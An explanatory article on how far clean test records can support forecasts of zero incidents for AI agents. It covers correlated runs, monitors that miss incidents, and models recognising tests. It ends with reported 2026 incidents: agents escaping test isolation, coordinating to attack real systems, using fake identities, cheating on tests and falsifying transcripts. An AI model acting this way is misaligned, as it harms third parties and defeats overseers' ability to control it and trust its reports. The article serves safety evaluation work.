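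Those results are encouraging for events whose frequency a clean record can only put an upper limit on, but the errors are still large. The average error for the riskiest query was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. The forecast was too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error, in 34% of cases. A simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores, instead of only the ten highest, was too low in 72%.

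The experiment on misaligned actions is closer to agent behaviour. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a model for a particular job. They gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. When no prompt in the test sample made the bad answer more likely than the good one, the forecast of the bad answer's highest probability in the larger sample was off by 14 percentage points on average. That is fairly accurate, but a model's quiz answers may not predict what it does when it has tools and a long task.

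The forecasts also assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries and differ only in number. That assumption can fail because attackers adapt to a model and ordinary users find new uses for it. Jones and colleagues compared tests with deployments up to about 1,000 times larger, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would have cost too much. They expect the trend to continue well beyond that range. That is plausible, but a straight line through ten points cannot show whether the next hundredfold increase will bring in a different kind of query.

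### Making rare outputs common

Another weakness is that most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, though a model can give the same dangerous instructions in many other words. Jones and colleagues did this because counting harmful answers over thousands of responses per query takes a lot of compute. They did count responses in a smaller experiment with 10,000 queries, and in three out of four cases they correctly forecast whether the highest elicitation probability would pass 50%.

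Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed why a single response per query is weak evidence that a model is safe. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without trying to bypass the models' safety training. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random samples per request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious model, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

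Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They add a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers, to the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common. They then sample answers from this unsafe version and weight each one to correct for the change. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as one-thousandth of an incident. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the original model's rate of harmful answers.

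This method gave about the same estimates as ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would most likely contain no harmful answers, and a clean result would support only an upper bound of 0.6%. The method needs fewer samples because it draws them from where harmful answers are common, and the researchers know exactly how much more common they are there.

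The estimated probability of harm also often changed by several orders of magnitude when another model rephrased the requests, even though it was not trying to defeat the safety training. For one request to the model Phi-4, the probability rose from about one in a million to 19% under the most harmful of 25 rewordings. A developer who tested only the original wording could have collected many thousands of clean responses and still badly underestimated the risk when a user phrased the request differently.

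For this reason, Angell and colleagues also forecast risk over many queries. They used estimates from 30% of the reworded requests to predict how likely the other 70% were to include one above a given level of risk, and the predictions matched the results well. They estimated the harm itself instead of using the single-sentence proxy of Jones and colleagues. However, the test was fairly easy because the split appears to have been random. Most of the original requests probably had rewordings in both groups, while real users would ask about things that appear in neither.

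The method requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that define it, so an outside critic of a commercial agent can't repeat the estimate. It also relies on another model to judge which answers are harmful. The experiments covered only single answers from models that don't reason at length before replying. Angell and colleagues explain how to extend the mathematics to conversations, but they did not test the extension. An agent's run may contain hundreds of actions, and small differences between the safe and unsafe versions could multiply across them until a few samples dominate the estimate.

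Outsiders can estimate the probability of a rare behaviour without access to a model's weights, using a method from *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026). At each stage, they keep the sampled prompts that produce the most extreme responses, then search among similar prompts for more extreme ones. Multiplying the shares kept at each stage gives the probability, so if three stages each keep the top 10%, the final group represents one prompt in 1,000. As few as 200 evaluations were enough for an estimate. Eshra and colleagues tested two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only for excessively long output. The prompts are artificial strings of tokens, and they warn that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in real use.

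The approach needs responses that can be more or less extreme, because the early stages have to show which prompts are getting closer to the behaviour being tested for. Output length works well for this. Deleting a file outside the folder is harder to test this way, since an agent that is about to do it may look exactly like one that isn't.

### Tasks that take several steps

Some incidents require an agent to get through several obstacles. To delete a protected file, for example, it might first have to find a password, log in as an administrator and change the permissions. Testers rarely see an agent complete the whole sequence, so they may divide it into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state before each one.

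Phuong and colleagues did this in 2024 to test whether Google's Gemini models could carry out tasks related to spreading on their own. One task, "Implement paper", had four milestones. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each made ten unaided attempts at every milestone and failed all 40. The published upper bound on the chance of completing the whole task in one trial was below one in 2,700.

That figure covers one trial, but an agent in use may try repeatedly. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, an October preprint by Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), reanalysed the record to find how many attempts an agent could make before there was no longer 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task was at most 1%. An attempt is one try at one milestone. The limit is 169 attempts if each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

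The calculation starts from the highest success rates the test can't rule out. If an agent had an 8.8% chance of passing each milestone, 40 failures in a row would still happen 2.5% of the time. For the bound, equal chances at the four milestones are the worst case the record allows.

An agent that loses all progress when it fails has to pass four milestones in a row. The chance of doing so from any given attempt is 0.088⁴, or about one in 16,600. Such a streak could begin at 166 places in 169 attempts, so the total chance is at most 166 times as large, or just under 1%. This slightly overstates the risk, because a streak can begin only when the agent is at the first milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues accounted for this in a computer-assisted proof, which raised the limit for staying under 1% from 169 attempts to 185.

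If the agent keeps its progress, it needs any four successes, with any number of failures between them. In 10 attempts, there are only 7 places for an uninterrupted streak of four, but 210 ways to choose which four attempts succeed. The chance of completing the task is about 0.8% after 10 attempts and 1.2% after 11. After 169 attempts, it is above 99.9%, although the agent's chance at each milestone is the same as before.

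While the risk is small, it is roughly Bp⁴ for B attempts if failures erase all progress, and (Bp)⁴/24 if they erase none. Doubling the number of attempts therefore doubles the risk in the first case and multiplies it by up to 16 in the second.

Whether progress is lost or kept greatly affects how much testing is needed. For a million attempts at a task with four milestones and a completion risk of at most one in 10,000, the best certificate that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give requires about 1,200 failed test attempts if progress is lost, so the test can be roughly 800 times smaller than the use it covers. If progress is kept, the certificate requires 16 million, and the test must again be many times larger than the use, as with ordinary one-step incidents.

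Developers have some control over which case applies. They can wipe an agent's working files, notes and login sessions after each failure, which may reduce the risk more than any test they could feasibly run. The wipe has to be complete. If a task has four milestones with a checkpoint after every two, and the agent keeps its progress from the first checkpoint after a failure, the amount of testing needed grows with the square root of the number of attempts, rather than with the fourth root as it would after a full reset.

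Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe their reanalysis as conditional, and the conditions are demanding. The agent must have no other route to the goal, and its chance of passing a milestone in use must never exceed its chance in the test, whatever happened earlier. The second condition may not hold, because a prepared state may be harder or easier than one the agent reaches by itself, and an agent that remembers its failures may improve. They cite Højmark and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that estimates based on milestones can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

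Even correct average success rates for each milestone aren't enough to predict how often an agent will complete a whole task. Suppose a task has two milestones, and a hidden condition, such as a misconfigured server, is present in 10% of deployments. Every attempt at either milestone succeeds when the condition is present and fails when it is absent. Separate tests would find a 10% success rate at each milestone. Multiplying the two rates gives a 1% chance of passing both on the first try, but the real chance is 10%, because an agent that passes the first milestone is certain to pass the second.

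## What makes a clean record weaker than its run count suggests?

Server configuration can also spoil a test of behaviour that takes only one step. Suppose an agent deletes files outside its folder whenever it works on a misconfigured server, and 10% of servers are misconfigured. If a developer makes 120 test runs on 120 randomly chosen servers, the chance that all of them are clean is about three in a million. If the developer makes all 120 runs on one randomly chosen server, the chance is 90%. Either way, the report of a clean result would read "120 runs, no incidents" and give an upper bound of 2.5% on the incident rate, a quarter of the true rate.

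### Runs that repeat one another

The usual correction replaces the number of runs with an effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would carry as much information. Suppose n runs come in groups of k, for example k attempts at each task. Let r be the correlation between the outcomes of two runs in the same group. It is 0 if runs in a group are no more alike than runs from different groups, and 1 if all the runs in a group always end the same way. Then:

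effective sample size = n/(1 + (k − 1)r)

This equals n when r is 0 and n/k, the number of groups, when r is 1. On the single server, k is 120 and r is 1, so the 120 runs count as one run, and the upper bound after one clean run is 95%. Statisticians devised the formula for averages, so it is an approximation for a clean record, and if anything it makes the bound slightly too high.

Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, applies the strictest version to 456 published runs of a customer-service agent for a simulated phone company, with four attempts at each of 114 tasks. One rule Huang checked allows at most one tool call per message, and the agent never broke it. If each run counts as independent, the upper bound on the violation rate is 0.66%, which Huang calls optimistic. If each task counts once, the bound is 2.6%.

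The best figure probably lies between the two, but a clean record can't show where, because estimating r requires some incidents, to see whether they cluster in the same tasks. The developer has to use a value from elsewhere. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly agents' success depended on the question, using up to 64 attempts at each one. The correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests finding and combining facts from several documents. With these values of r, the 456 phone-company runs would be worth between about 138 and 240 independent runs, and the bound would lie between 1.2% and 2.2%.

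Those correlations describe right and wrong answers, and misbehaviour may cluster differently. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a study of how coding agents report their own work, found correlations of only 0.08 to 0.16 between sessions in the same code repository. Even a low correlation matters when the groups are large. At r = 0.1, 1,000 sessions spread evenly over ten repositories provide about as much information as 92 independent sessions.

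A developer can avoid much of the loss by running more tasks and repeating each one fewer times. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend the same approach for measuring success. The table shows how much evidence 400 clean runs provide when r is 0.5.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 0.75% |
| 100 | 4 | 160 | 1.9% |
| 40 | 10 | 73 | 4.0% |
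| 10 | 40 | 20 | 14% |

Without a reliable estimate of r, counting tasks is safer than counting runs. Even the task count is too high if the tasks resemble one another, for example because a language model wrote them all from one template.

Clustering can also make a zero-count prediction more likely to come true without lowering the average incident rate. Suppose 200 customers each give an agent 100 tasks, and the incident rate is one in 10,000. If incidents occur independently, all 20,000 tasks stay clean 14% of the time. Now suppose a faulty set-up affects one customer in 10,000 and causes a deletion in every task for that customer. The average rate is the same, but a prediction of no incidents comes true 98% of the time. In nearly all the remaining cases, one customer suffers 100 deletions. A developer could therefore have good reason to predict no incidents, but would be wrong to treat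 that prediction as a promise of safety.

### Restarted counts

A tester can also get a clean record by discarding the failures. An agent with a true incident rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs in a row without an incident (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). A tester who restarts the count after each incident will therefore get 300 clean runs eventually, after an average of about 1,940 runs and 19 incidents. At a true rate of 2%, this would take about 21,000 runs on average, which is still feasible for an automated test. Anyone who saw only the last 300 of those runs would calculate an upper bound of 1%, half the true rate.

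This can happen without dishonesty. After an incident, researchers can usually find something to tidy up in the prompt or the test environment, and the earlier runs then seem out of date.

Checking the results after every run is easy to confuse with restarting, but it is harmless here if the first incident ends the attempt. In many statistical tests, a researcher who keeps checking and stops when the result is favourable will be wrong too often, because a bad start can turn into a good result later. A clean record can't recover from an incident in this way.

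Suppose an agent has a true incident rate of 1%. The upper bound falls below 1%, and so becomes wrong, only after 299 clean runs. The agent completes that many in just under 5% of attempts, however often the tester checks the results. If it has an incident at run 40, the attempt ends. If the tester runs out of money at run 150, the bound is 2%, which is still above the true rate. The same reasoning works for any other rate, so a tester may stop at any point for any reason and use the number of clean runs completed so far. A restart breaks the guarantee because it gives the agent another 5% chance of reaching 299 clean runs.

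The case for starting a new count is much stronger when the developer has repaired the agent, because the old runs then describe an agent that no longer exists, but only if the repair worked. If the developer adds a sentence to the prompt and the rate of misbehaviour stays at 1%, the new count leaves out old runs that still apply. A few clean repeats of the task that went wrong are weak evidence that the problem has gone. If the agent deletes a file in 10% of its attempts at that task and the repair does nothing, there is still a 35% chance that the next ten attempts will be clean. Removing the agent's write permission is a better reason for a new count, since the developer can check the permission directly.

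Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, used a procedure that would suit testing a repaired agent. They wrote a controller, a program that makes an agent's routine decisions without calling the language model, for the phone-company tasks that Huang studied. They built three versions, and the second and third each fixed problems revealed by the previous test. They built each version using only training tasks, froze it, and then tested it on tasks drawn at random from the rest. They recorded every test publicly before they had any result, and reported the three versions separately. Their tests measured how many tasks the controller solved, but the same steps would stop a developer from repairing an agent for one known task and then presenting that task as new evidence.

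Even a series of honest repairs needs a statistical correction. If ten versions each have a true misbehaviour rate of 1%, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them completes 300 clean runs. To correct for this, the developer can, for example, allow a 2.5% chance of error on the first attempt, 1.25% on the second, and so on, halving it each time. The total chance of ever making a false claim then stays below 5%, no matter how many attempts there are. To support a ceiling of 1%, the first attempt needs 368 clean runs, the second 437 and the third 505, compared with 299 for a developer who allows only one attempt. Each new attempt needs only about 69 more runs than the one before, so a developer has little to gain by hiding earlier attempts.

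### Differences between test and use

A developer tests a combination of parts. Huang lists these as the model and its settings, the prompt, the policy documents, the tools, the permissions and the environment, which includes the users and their tasks. Changing any of them can change the incident rate, so the bound may no longer hold.

In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) measured how much some of these choices matter. They gave a coding agent four scientific tasks, such as using images to estimate how far away galaxies are, and varied five of its settings over more than 18,000 runs. The agent's score depended more on how much information the prompt gave, from the task alone to a full recipe, than on the time limit or the size of the model. Asking the agent to verify its answer hardly changed how it checked its work, but giving it a dedicated verification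 tool changed this substantially.

These results concern competence, and an incident rate might respond differently, but they still give a developer reason to doubt that a clean record applies after the prompt or tools change. About 54% of the variation in scores came from repeating the same configuration, so a developer who compares only a handful of runs before and after a change could easily miss its effect.

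If users bring the same kinds of task as the test but in different proportions, the developer can reweight the results to match. For Claude Code, Do and colleagues found deletion rates of zero in coding and 12% in file management, so the overall rate can depend heavily on the mix of tasks. If 90% of users' tasks were coding and 10% were file management, the overall rate would be about 1.2%, or 240 deletions in 20,000 tasks. Reweighting works only if the developer has tested every kind of task that users bring, and it can't correct for differences that nobody has measured.

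Nearly all tests also differ from real use in that they look like tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the work behind OpenAI's forecasts of model behaviour. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts as evaluations in each of six groups of traditional tests, but only 5.38% of about 300,000 production conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mainly on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The production conversations it mistook for tests often came from users trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

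The copy of GPT-5.2 that classified the transcripts could see the whole run and had a direct question to answer. The copy that did the work had neither advantage, so it does not follow that GPT-5.2 knew it was being tested 99% of the time. Williams and colleagues also searched the working model's written reasoning for statements that it was in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. They found such statements in 26.8% of runs in tests for scheming (covertly pursuing goals of its own), in 1.2% of runs in tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), in 0.018% of production conversations, and in none of the runs in the four groups of capability tests.

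These percentages don't measure changes in behaviour. A model can recognise a test and still act as it would have anyway, or it can adapt its behaviour without writing down that it has noticed the test. Williams and colleagues report that, according to an automated monitor, thoughts about evaluation affected the model's decisions more often in the alignment tests than in simulated conversations. That makes the concern reasonable, but it doesn't show how much an incident rate would rise outside a test.

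Suppose an agent completes 1,000 clean test runs, and 99% of them are recognisable as tests. If the agent behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test, the upper bound on its misbehaviour rate is 0.3%. If it never misbehaves in a test it recognises, only ten of the runs could have revealed an incident, and the bound is 26%. Knowing how recognisable the tests are isn't enough to determine where the right bound lies between these extremes.

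The developer can narrow the range by making the test look more like real use. The classifier labelled 5.12% of OpenAI's replayed conversations as evaluations, almost the same share as in production. If about 950 of 1,000 clean runs could pass for real use, even the pessimistic assumption gives a bound of 0.32%. A test that passes for real use can still differ from it in other ways, and OpenAI traced its largest forecast errors mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments.

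### Missed incidents

So far every calculation has assumed that the tester notices each incident. Let s be the detection rate, the share of real incidents that the monitoring finds. A run then shows up as an incident with probability ps, so a record of n runs looks clean with probability (1 − ps)^n. Setting this to 0.05, as before, gives ps of about 3/n, and therefore:

p is at most about 3/(ns)

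If a monitor finds only half of all incidents, the upper bound on the incident rate doubles. If it finds none, a clean record sets no bound, however many runs the developer makes.

Automated graders often miss a large share of violations. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model acting as judge with a stricter method that also checks the agent's tool calls and the server logs against written rules. The judge alone missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the stricter method found, or 44%. With a detection rate of 56%, 1,000 clean runs support a ceiling of about 0.54% on the violation rate, not the 0.3% that perfect detection would give. Because the sample has only 27 violations, the detection rate could be as low as about 38%, which would raise the ceiling to 0.8%. The detection rate could be lower still, because the comparison leaves out violations that both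 methods missed.

Some kinds of failure are even harder for a judge to recognise. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied agents that tell a customer a task is complete when it isn't. If reviewers read only the tenth of runs that the best language-model judge rated most suspicious, they would find 13% of these false claims, barely more than the 10% expected from a random selection. With a simple classifier trained on word patterns, they would find 72%. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success. If reviewers found no false claims in the flagged tenth of 1,000 runs, the upper bound on the rate of false claims would be 2.3% with the judge and 0.42% with the classifier.

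Developers can test how good their monitoring is by planting incidents and counting how many it finds. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) did this for agents that work with simulated hospital records. It took runs that had passed strict checks and planted one error in each of 416 copies, such as a tenfold overdose, an order for the wrong patient or a missing laboratory check. The benchmark's original grader accepted all 38 runs with a missing laboratory check, so a clean record from that grader would be no evidence that agents perform those checks. Language-model judges combined with a rule-based checker that could read the full hospital record found 97% of the planted errors.

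Ghafouri also gave the judges the correct version of each run, because a judge can find every error by flagging everything. Judges that saw only the agent's final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs and about the same share of the faulty ones. When they also saw the agent's actions and the record system's replies, they flagged 7% of the correct runs and most of the faulty ones.

If a monitor finds all 20 of 20 planted incidents, the result shows only that its detection rate is at least 86%, at 95% confidence. A monitor with a detection rate of 86% would still find all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). The calculation is the same as for a clean record, with misses in place of incidents. To show a detection rate of at least 99% at the same confidence, the monitor would have to find 299 out of 299.

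Uncertainty about s adds uncertainty to the bound on p. To keep the total chance of error at 5%, the developer can allow 2.5% for each estimate. Detecting 20 out of 20 then supports a detection rate of at least 83%, and 1,000 clean runs support a ceiling of 3.7/(1,000 × 0.83), or about 0.44%.

Planted incidents may also be easier to find than real ones. An agent that accidentally deletes a file may do so in the middle of a long command that nobody thought to imitate. Hand-labelling avoids this problem because people search real runs for incidents and compare what they find with the monitor's verdicts. They also have to search runs that the monitor did not flag. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) handles this by drawing a random sample from each of several groups of transcripts and reweighting the results to represent the whole set.

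This approach works poorly for rare incidents. Suppose a monitor flags 100 of 10,000 runs, and reviewers confirm 20 of those as incidents. They then read 300 of the other 9,900 runs and find nothing. That sample is itself a clean record, with the same weakness as the one they set out to check. By the usual bound, up to 1% of the unflagged runs, or about 98, could still be incidents. The monitor's detection rate could therefore be anywhere from 17% (20 of 118) to 100%.

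Reviewers who can see the monitor's verdict may also tend to agree with it. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), one reviewer checked 90 agent runs with the automatic labels visible, and for 67 of them confirmed all the labels in a single step. The paper acknowledges that this favours agreement. Even so, one of the automatic flags caught only 50% to 71% of the cases the reviewer identified.

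An average detection rate can hide a complete failure to detect one kind of incident. Huang trained a monitor to predict which phone-company runs would fail, and it flagged 161 of the 231 that did, or 70%. It flagged none of the 30 runs in which the agent restored a phone line after its contract had ended, which the company's policy forbids. The benchmark had scored 22 of those 30 runs as successes, so the monitor had learned from labels that were wrong for most of them. A developer who put s = 0.7 into the formula would get a reassuring bound on forbidden restorations, even though the monitor had never caught one. Detection rates usually differ less between behaviours. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), which tested agents with long-term memory, a judge found 61 of 62 breaches of confidentiality and 55 of 64 unauthorised actions. Developers therefore need to estimate s separately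 for each behaviour they make a claim about.

Asking the same judge again adds little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) used the same effective-sample-size formula and found that ten ratings of the same item by one language model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings, across 21 combinations of model and prompt on one benchmark. A judge that overlooks a deletion once will probably overlook it again, much as the developer's single server gave the same answer 120 times. For file deletions, a program that compares the disk before and after each run would be a better second check.

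A single fault in the grading software can affect every run. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, traced one such fault in tests based on τ-bench, a widely used customer-service benchmark. The benchmark's scoring function wrote the correct answer into the database and didn't restore the agent's version afterwards. The benchmark's own software never read the database again, so its scores were right. Chen's software did, so it compared the correct answer with itself and recorded success in 94.3% of 4,320 runs. When Chen replayed the agents' actions on a clean database, the success rate fell to 65.5%. Chen then planted 57 defects in the scoring function and built checks that caught 54 of them. A developer could test an incident detector in the same way before treating a lack of alerts as evidence that no incidents occurred.

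The corrections for dependence and missed incidents multiply. Suppose the developer's 120 useful runs were three attempts at each of 40 tasks, with a correlation of 0.5, making them worth 60 independent runs. If the monitor finds 56% of deletions, as the judge in *Claw-Eval* did for safety violations, the upper bound is 3/(60 × 0.56), or about 9%. Without either correction, it would be 3/120, or 2.5%. Even the 9% bound assumes that users' tasks are like those in the test.

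## What do the agent incidents of 2026 show about expecting zero?

The arithmetic suggests that a flat prediction of zero will often fail when an agent does far more work in use than in testing. We know less about how often such predictions have failed in practice, because people rarely register them. OpenAI's hypothesis of no new misbehaviour seems to be the only public case in which someone predicted zero incidents for an AI agent and later recorded the outcome. The incidents below therefore test informal expectations, not registered predictions.

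The nearest case is a registered study that found no cheating in two models but had not predicted that result. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) gave agents coding tasks in which one test contradicted the written instructions, so an agent could pass every test only by cheating. Each agent worked with a scripted teammate, who admitted to cheating, reported the problem honestly or stayed silent. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each cheated in none of 180 runs, while the other five models cheated in 86% of theirs. The registered hypotheses gave only the direction of each effect, for example that a cheating teammate would make cheating more common. Ozer and colleagues knew that two models had never cheated in an earlier study, and kept them to see whether a bad example could change that.

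A prediction of "no cheating in the next 180 runs" would have come true for each of the two Claude models, but it would only modestly support a broader claim. For each model, 180 clean runs give an upper bound of 1.7% on the cheating rate, but the runs repeated the same 20 tasks, and counting each task once raises the bound to 14%. A single message can also matter a lot. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 45% of runs with the honest teammate and in 98% with the cheating one.

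### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

On 28 July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers during a test of agents' hacking skills. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes the test, in which agents built on seven models had to solve a challenge inside a simulated network. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to win approval for it. A human maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

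AISI attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Observed rate | 95% upper bound if runs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 13% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 6.6% |

The zero is weak evidence that the five other models are safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, because at a rate of 1 in 35 there is a 28% chance that all 44 runs are clean. The contrast with Mythos 5 is much clearer. At its observed rate, the chance of 44 clean runs is only about 3 in 100,000. However, the 44 runs are divided among five models. If each model made about nine, the upper bound for any one model would be 28%, higher than the observed rate for Mythos 5.

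However, the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and instructions for reusing accounts and other material it had left behind. Later agents found and used this material. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Without the earlier agent, GPT-5.6 Sol might also have had a clean record.

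AISI says that the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity, so the 10 runs represent fewer than 10 independent failures. The 44 clean runs may also amount to fewer than 44 independent observations. Their timing matters too, because a run that ended before any agent left material behind took place in a different environment from one that began afterwards.

AISI had not registered a prediction, but the report describes what it expected. It had allowed the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and did not anticipate that they would use it to target real people. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It also did not specifically tell the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

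An acceptable risk is usually above zero, so AISI's expectation was probably closer to an unstated ceiling on the incident rate. For 122 runs to have a 95% chance of producing no incidents, the rate must be no higher than about one in 2,400 runs. Justifying that forecast of zero from a clean record alone would take about 1,100, 2,300 or 7,100 clean runs under the same conditions, depending on which of the three methods described earlier is used. Runs with earlier, less capable models would not count towards that total.

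The test conditions probably made incidents more likely than in ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, which the public cannot do. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope, though some agents exceeded that scope even with the correct instructions. AISI is also unsure when the agents understood that their actions were affecting the real world, or how far they believed they were in a fictional scenario. The incidents show that such behaviour is possible in that test, but AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely it is elsewhere.

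Observers disagreed about how surprising the incidents were. Willison (2026) found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, similarly said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that an AI system asked to hack will hack. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI systems, was more worried because agents from several developers had taken routes that their operators had not authorised. All three commented after the event. If Willison had registered even a rough estimate of the incident rate beforehand, it could have been checked against the results.

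### Anthropic's search through old runs

In some of its own tests, Anthropic had made the stronger assumption that the agents had no internet access at all. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations in six runs. Anthropic counted these as three incidents because four of the runs affected the same organisation. The models' prompts described their environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The environment belonged to Irregular, a company that runs such tests.

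The statement that there was no internet access was a claim that the environment made access impossible. Checking the connection before the first run could have refuted it.

The earliest of the three incidents in these tests dated from April, but Anthropic did not find any of them until the review, in late July. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed anything either. The absence of reports was therefore very weak evidence that nothing had happened.

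The review itself was incomplete because the AI agent Anthropic used to search for relevant transcripts missed a set of runs that also had internet access. When Anthropic examined these runs in August, it found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so the count published in July was too low. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no more cases. SecurityWeek reports only that it found no further cases of comparable or greater severity, so there may have been less serious ones.

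These counts can produce very different rates. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, while four in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. The second rate is more than 2,500 times lower, though no agent behaved better. Neither total measures exposure to the risk, because such an incident could happen only in a run with an open connection. If the test that produced the four related runs had consisted of only 20 runs, its incident rate would have been 20%.

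The number of incidents also depends on whether the definition requires the agent to know that its target is real. If any unauthorised access to a real system is an incident, all six runs in the July disclosure count. If the agent must also continue after recognising that the system is real, only the four runs with Claude Opus 4.7 count. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet but concluded that it was still in a simulation, and a newer research model stopped once it realised that its target was real. Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and warns that three isolated cases are not a controlled comparison of the models.

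An OpenAI model also broke into a real website during a test that Irregular ran, after a misconfiguration gave the model internet access. OpenAI says Irregular reported related incidents in the same testing environment involving other developers. Incidents at several companies may therefore share one cause, which slightly weakens Hobbhahn's argument that the number of developers affected shows how hard the problem is to fix. The AISI incidents and the attack on Hugging Face did not depend on Irregular's misconfiguration.

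### One attack by 700 agents

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI attributes much of the activity to an internal research model it did not intend to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had run the test without the cyber safeguards, system prompts and automatic review it uses for released products.

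METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 joined the attack. Probably between 1% and 4% of the agents launched therefore took part.

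METR examined about 1,300 transcripts, but only from agents that had used the message board, so dividing 700 by 1,300 would not give an incident rate. METR also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record, so a transcript that looks clean may not show everything an agent did.

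The Hugging Face hack can be counted as one incident or about 700, depending on the purpose of the count. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes that people had previously believed only one or two agents were involved. Either count falsifies a prediction of zero, but the choice between them can decide whether a rate ceiling holds. Suppose OpenAI had launched 50,000 agents and claimed an incident rate of at most one per 1,000 agents. That ceiling would allow about 50 incidents on average, so one incident would be well within it and 700 would be far above it.

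Counted by run, there were about 700 incidents, but many agents joined after reading messages from others, so the failures were not independent. If agents acted independently, each with a 1.4% chance of attacking, nearly every batch of 50,000 would produce between 600 and 800 attackers. When agents recruit one another, one batch may produce none and the next thousands. A developer should therefore report both the number of runs involved and the number of separate events, and test a rate ceiling on groups of agents that cannot influence one another.

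Even separate batches may not be independent. OpenAI says the research agents that set up the July message board were trained when agents already had an earlier board and internet access. That training may have made the July attack more likely.

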